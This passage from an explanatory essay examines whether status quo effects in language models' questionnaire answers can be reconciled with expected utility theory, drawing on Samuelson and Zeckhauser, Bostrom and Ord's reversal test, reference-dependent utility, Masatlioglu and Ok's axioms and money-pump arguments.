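The contradiction disappears if switching itself lowers utility by some amount k. The chooser then keeps A if EU(A) is at least EU(B) − k, and keeps B if EU(B) is at least EU(A) − k. Both conditions hold whenever the two expected utilities are no more than k apart. Samuelson and Zeckhauser give the example of a company that buys a computer system and then favours compatible equipment, because replacing everything would be too expensive.

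This explanation can be tested if the switching cost is stable. *Costly switching from a status quo* (2018) applies it to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who starts out cooperating will keep cooperating if the gain from defecting is smaller than the switching cost. The study derives the conditions that cooperation rates must meet across games with different payoffs, and finds that data from an earlier experiment meet them.

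A language model answering a questionnaire does no more work to name one carrier than to name the other. The only possible costs are those of the company in the story, and the prompt can rule them out.

The status quo may instead be evidence about which option is better. Suppose the better carrier has a utility of 100 to the company and the worse one 0, and that the previous manager had a 70% chance of picking the better one. Without other information, the current carrier has an expected utility of 70 and the other 30, whichever carrier is current. Knowing which carrier is current changes the probabilities of the outcomes but not their utilities, so staying is consistent with expected utility theory.

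Experience can also produce a status quo effect. Samuelson and Zeckhauser discuss a model by the economist Richard Schmalensee in which a buyer chooses between two brands, each with, say, an 80% chance of being reliable. The first choice doesn't matter, but once a brand has proved reliable, switching means giving up a brand known to be reliable for one that has only an 80% chance. Two buyers with identical tastes can therefore have good reason to stay loyal to different brands.

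Samuelson and Zeckhauser mostly reject such explanations for their own results, except on the road safety budget question. That question gives so little information that a student could reasonably assume somebody had picked the current split for a reason. Horton gave language models the same question, so the same explanation could apply to their answers.

If an experimenter tells the chooser that a coin toss determined the current option, the status quo label gives no information about that option's quality. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment in which students received either a mug or a bar of chocolate at random and could then swap. About 90% kept what they had, although random assignment gave them no evidence about which gift was better. In language models, the information explanation needs particular care because a model can also treat the label as evidence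 against the current option, as may have happened in the management tests. Unless researchers specify beforehand what the chooser should infer from the label, they can explain any result this way.

### Keeping A and moving to A

Another defence draws on the mug experiment. Bostrom and Ord point out that students may have become attached to their gifts. If so, they responded rationally to a liking that was itself neither rational nor irrational. Keeping a mug one likes and acquiring an identical mug would then be different outcomes.

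Suppose keeping either carrier has a utility of 10 and moving to either has a utility of 8. The chooser then maximises utility by staying with the current carrier, whichever it is. The original contradiction depended on A being the same outcome in both cases, but under this defence keeping A and moving to A are different outcomes.

The difficulty is that the defence works for any pattern of choices:

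| Choice when A is current | Choice when B is current | One utility for each carrier | Separate utilities for keeping and moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Possible | Possible |
| B | B | Possible | Possible |
| A | B | Impossible, unless indifferent | Possible |
| B | A | Impossible, unless indifferent | Possible |

A theory that allows all four rows predicts nothing about this choice. To make the theory testable, we have to limit the extra value of staying, for example by assuming it is the same for all similar decisions. If a customer's phone contracts show that staying is worth $30 to them, the theory then predicts they will refuse an offer that saves $20 and accept one that saves $40.

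Someone with a switching cost of $30 would make the same choices, so behaviour alone can't separate the two explanations. But the explanations differ in whether the chooser should try to correct the effect. Keeping a mug is good for a person partly because they are fond of it. If a model advising a company favours the current carrier because of the label, the company gains nothing from that preference.

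### The reversal test

The philosophers Bostrom and Ord use "status quo bias" only for an inappropriate preference for the current state, and propose a reversal test to identify it. They apply the test to people who believe that raising human intelligence through safe genetic engineering would have bad consequences overall. Most of those people would presumably oppose lowering intelligence too, so they must think the current level is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction would make things worse.

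Intelligence could have many levels, and only a few of them can be local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one. Bostrom and Ord conclude that anyone who opposes both raising and lowering intelligence should explain why, and that we should suspect status quo bias if they can't.

Expected utility models can sometimes justify a preference for the status quo. Evolution has probably kept the human heart at about the right size for the body. The metric system may be better than American units, but switching could cost more than it's worth. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit and would require changes to clothes, buildings and vehicles. A change can also be too risky if its expected losses exceed its expected gains.

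To deal with such replies, Bostrom and Ord propose a double reversal test, using the following story:

1. A chemical in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and nobody can remove it. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to compensate. Most people would accept the therapy.
2. Years later, the chemical is disappearing. If nobody intervenes, intelligence will rise above its original level.
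3. Almost nobody would poison the water again to prevent this. But the result is the same as if people had used the therapy without any chemical in the water, so there is a strong case for using it in that situation too.

The story separates two meanings of "status quo", the present level of intelligence and whatever happens if nobody acts. It deals less well with the expense and risk of change. By the third step, people have already paid for the therapy and taken its risks, so their willingness to keep its benefits doesn't show that they should accept the expense and risk in the first place.

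The reversal test applies only to things that can go up or down, such as budgets, and not to a choice between two carriers. Someone who opposes both raising the car safety programme's share from 60% to 70% and lowering it to 50% must think that 60% is about right. That isn't very suspicious, because extra spending on either programme probably brings smaller and smaller benefits, so the best split may well lie somewhere in the middle. The current split also has a fair chance of being the best, or tied for best, of the only four on the list. Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less conclusive for large changes.

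Changing which option is labelled the status quo gives stronger evidence. If a model treats 60% as the best share when 60% is current, and 50% as the best when 50% is current, the share it prefers depends on the label. The two judgments can't both be right about the same programmes unless switching costs or information explain the difference.

### Reference-dependent utility

Some economists and psychologists have changed expected utility theory rather than defend it. In *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1991) built loss aversion into a theory of consumer choice.

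In a simple version, each option has a score on several attributes, and the chooser switches only if the gains from switching exceed λ times the losses. Suppose switching from carrier A to carrier B gains 10 points for speed and loses 7 for reliability. Switching back then gains 7 points for reliability and loses 10 for speed.

| Weight of losses (λ) | Moving from A to B | Moving from B to A | Result |
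|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − 7 = +3 | 7 − 10 = −3 | Chooses B from either side |
| 1.2 | 10 − 8.4 = +1.6 | 7 − 12 = −5 | Chooses B from either side |
| 2 | 10 − 14 = −4 | 7 − 20 = −13 | Stays put from either side |
| 0.5 | 10 − 3.5 = +6.5 | 7 − 5 = +2 | Switches from either side |

If losses count double, the chooser stays with whichever carrier is current, even though B has the higher total score. Labeling one carrier as current creates this bias without any switching cost or extra information. The chooser stays with either carrier only if λ is above 10/7 (about 1.43), and a larger advantage for B would require a higher λ. If B were better on both attributes, moving to it would involve no loss, so the chooser would always switch.

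The last row reproduces the preference for change in the management tests, but only by giving losses less weight than gains. This explanation is awkward because the same models were loss-averse on average.

This approach can improve predictions. *Reference dependence, loss aversion and brand choice*, a study of purchases recorded by shop scanners, found that a reference-dependent logit model fitted consumers' choices better than a standard one, including in later periods that the researchers had not used to fit it. But the economist Laura Blow warns that the theory can fit virtually any data on consumer demand unless researchers can model the reference point and assume constant sensitivity. Constant sensitivity roughly means that the weight of an attribute depends on whether it is above or below its reference level, not on how far away it is. The table above is based on this assumption.

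Loss aversion may also not be the whole explanation. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found status quo effects in questions that mentioned no gains or losses, including the one about the road safety budget. People could still have seen a cut to the car programme as a loss. It is harder to see what anyone loses by choosing a different car colour, but the colour effect did not replicate in 2021, so it is weak evidence against loss aversion.

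### Switching only to something better in every way

In *Rational choice with status quo bias*, Masatlioglu and Ok (2005) propose a theory that allows status quo bias and includes standard choice theory as a special case. Roughly, a decision maker gives up the current option only for one that is better by every criterion. If several options are, the decision maker picks the one with the highest overall utility.

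Here is an invented example with three carriers. Overall utility is the sum of the two scores.

| Carrier | Speed | Reliability | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 14 |

Under neutral framing, the chooser picks B. If A is the current carrier, B fails the test because it is less reliable than A, so the chooser switches to C. If B or C is the current carrier, the chooser stays, because no other carrier is better on both criteria.

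The case where A is current shows that a status quo can affect a decision even when the chooser abandons the current option. The basic logit model in the road safety test can't represent this, because in that model labelling A as current never changes the order of B and C.

The criteria don't have to be visible to the researcher. Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, start from conditions on choices and derive the utility function and the constraint on switching from them. Apart from a technical condition about continuity, their more general model has three axioms:

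- Consistency with the same status quo: if the status quo stays the same and at least one chosen option is still available, removing other options doesn't change the choice. Someone who chooses C from all three carriers while A is current also chooses C when only A and C are available.
- Weak status quo bias: being current never hurts an option in a choice between two. If the chooser would leave A for B, they would also be willing to choose B under neutral framing. If they would choose B under neutral framing, they would also be willing to keep it when it is current.
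- Status quo irrelevance: a sufficiently bad status quo has no effect. Someone who will be homeless unless they accept a job in Boston or San Diego should choose between the jobs as if there were no status quo.

Let S be the set of available options and x the current one. Let Q(x) be the set of options that the chooser finds acceptable from the position of x, including x itself. Choices that satisfy the axioms have this representation:

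choice from S when x is current = the option in both S and Q(x) with the highest U

Without a status quo, the chooser takes the option in S with the highest U. The three axioms don't link Q(x) for one status quo to Q(x) for another. Masatlioglu and Ok therefore also consider a stronger axiom, which says that if the chooser would pick an option when it isn't the status quo, it must be their only choice when it is. With this axiom, Q(x) contains the options that beat x according to a fixed list of criteria, as in the table.

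U is an ordinary utility function. We would also have to require independence over lotteries to make it an expected utility function. The theory could then keep expected utility for neutral choices and use the constraint to describe what the status quo changes.

Status quo irrelevance is the most debatable axiom. Masatlioglu and Ok give the example of someone with a job in New York who would certainly leave it for a job in either Boston or San Diego. Having the New York job might still make the Boston job more attractive, because Boston is also on the East Coast, but the axiom doesn't allow this.

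The theory also rules out a strict preference for change. Suppose someone always switches from A to B and from B to A. By the first half of weak status quo bias, they would be willing to choose either option under neutral framing. By the second half, they would be willing to keep either one when it is the status quo, which contradicts the assumption. If the scores in the management tests reflect real preferences and not a flaw in the wording, this theory can't describe those models.

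Masatlioglu and Ok also show that a chooser in their model can have status quo bias without an endowment effect. The mug prices reported by Tak and colleagues, which ran opposite to the endowment effect, therefore do not by themselves rule out status quo bias.

### Money pumps

A common argument for the axioms of expected utility is that people who violate them can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts with A. A trader who owns B and C can charge them $1 to swap A for C, another $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. This sequence of trades, called a money pump, leaves the person with A again and $3 less. Andrews cites Chadwick and colleagues (2025), who found that circular preferences leave language models open to this kind of exploitation.

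Status quo bias alone doesn't create a money pump, because the chooser refuses to trade. In the reference-dependent example, someone who gives losses double weight won't pay to move from A to B or from B to A. This is true of longer circles too. By the time the chooser is back at the starting point, the gains on each attribute equal the losses. If the gains add up to G, the values of all the moves add up to

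G − λG = (1 − λ)G

If λ is 1 or more, this total is zero or negative, so at least one move isn't worth making.

Masatlioglu and Ok's chooser is safe from money pumps for a similar reason when a fixed list of criteria determines which options are acceptable. Each trade has to pass every criterion. A complete money pump would take the chooser from "A" to "A with $3 less", which can't be an improvement if the criteria include having more money.

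A preference for change is more dangerous. If λ is 0.5, both moves look worthwhile, so a trader could charge a small fee for each one. The management tests didn't involve repeated trades or fees, so they don't show that anyone could exploit the models this way. An agent that remembers its earlier trades might also notice the pattern and stop.

The harm from status quo bias is missed gains, which can occur without anyone tricking the decision maker into a bad trade. A company that keeps its carrier when an equally good one offers a $50 rebate loses $50, or $1,000 if it does this for twenty contracts.

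The bias also lets whoever sets the starting point influence the final choice. In the example with three carriers, starting with A leads to C, but starting with B leads to B. Bostrom and Ord cite a survey in which two groups of California electricity customers, one with very reliable service and one with cheaper, less reliable service, chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the first group preferred to keep their service, and only 5.7% chose the service the second group had. In the second group, 58.3% preferred to keep their service and 5.8% chose the more reliable option. Some customers may have adapted to the service they had, but a company that expects this pattern can influence what its customers will want by choosing what they get first.

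### Three uses of expected utility

Economists use expected utility theory to say what people should choose, to predict what they will choose, and to infer what they value. A status quo effect causes different problems for each use.

A status quo effect doesn't refute expected utility theory as a standard for good choices, because a label that changes a decision doesn't show that labels should matter. If the outcomes and the evidence are the same under both labels, strictly preferring a different option under each label violates the theory. Identifying which choice is wrong requires information about the payoffs or the chooser's goals.

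A more serious objection is that the standard may be too demanding. Someone choosing between two very different careers may be unable to rank them, and a $50 bonus for one may not settle the choice. It could then be reasonable to keep the current career, whichever it is. The bonus test rules out indifference but not uncertainty about how to compare the options. Expected utility theory excludes such uncertainty only by assuming completeness, which not everyone accepts as a requirement of rationality. This defence is less convincing when a goal such as maximum profit determines how to compare the options.

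A status quo effect is a more direct problem for predicting behaviour. Samuelson and Zeckhauser saw their results as challenging the view that the rational choice model describes all economic behaviour. If a language model's choices depend on which option is labelled as current, a utility function that fits its answers perfectly under neutral framing will make wrong predictions once one option has that label. Adding a bonus for the current option can correct this, as long as the bonus carries over to new decisions. It doesn't seem to for GPT-4o, which leaned toward the current option in the road safety test and away from it in the management tests. A useful theory would have to predict when the label makes a model more likely to choose an option and when it makes the model less likely to. Neither reference-dependent utility nor Masatlioglu and Ok's theory does this.

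Researchers who use the theory to infer values risk mistaking the effect of the label for a preference. In the earlier example, the model chose A 60% of the time when A was current. From those answers alone, a researcher would conclude that A's utility was 0.41 higher than B's, but the estimate was 0.10 after allowing for the label. Andrews recommends giving a model a fixed role for each set of questions before testing whether its answers are consistent. By the same logic, researchers should either keep the status quo fixed or record it and include it in the analysis.

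Exchanging the labels may still not show which option the model prefers. The estimate of 0.10 assumed that both options gained equally from being current. Suppose instead that the label adds 0.51 to A's utility but only 0.10 to B's, and that without the label B's utility is 0.10 higher than A's. The model would still choose A 60% of the time when A is current and 45% of the time when B is current. Researchers therefore also need to ask the question with neutral framing. The model would then choose A about 52.5% of the time if the equal-gain assumption is right and about 47.5% if the unequal gains are, so they need enough answers to detect a difference of five points.
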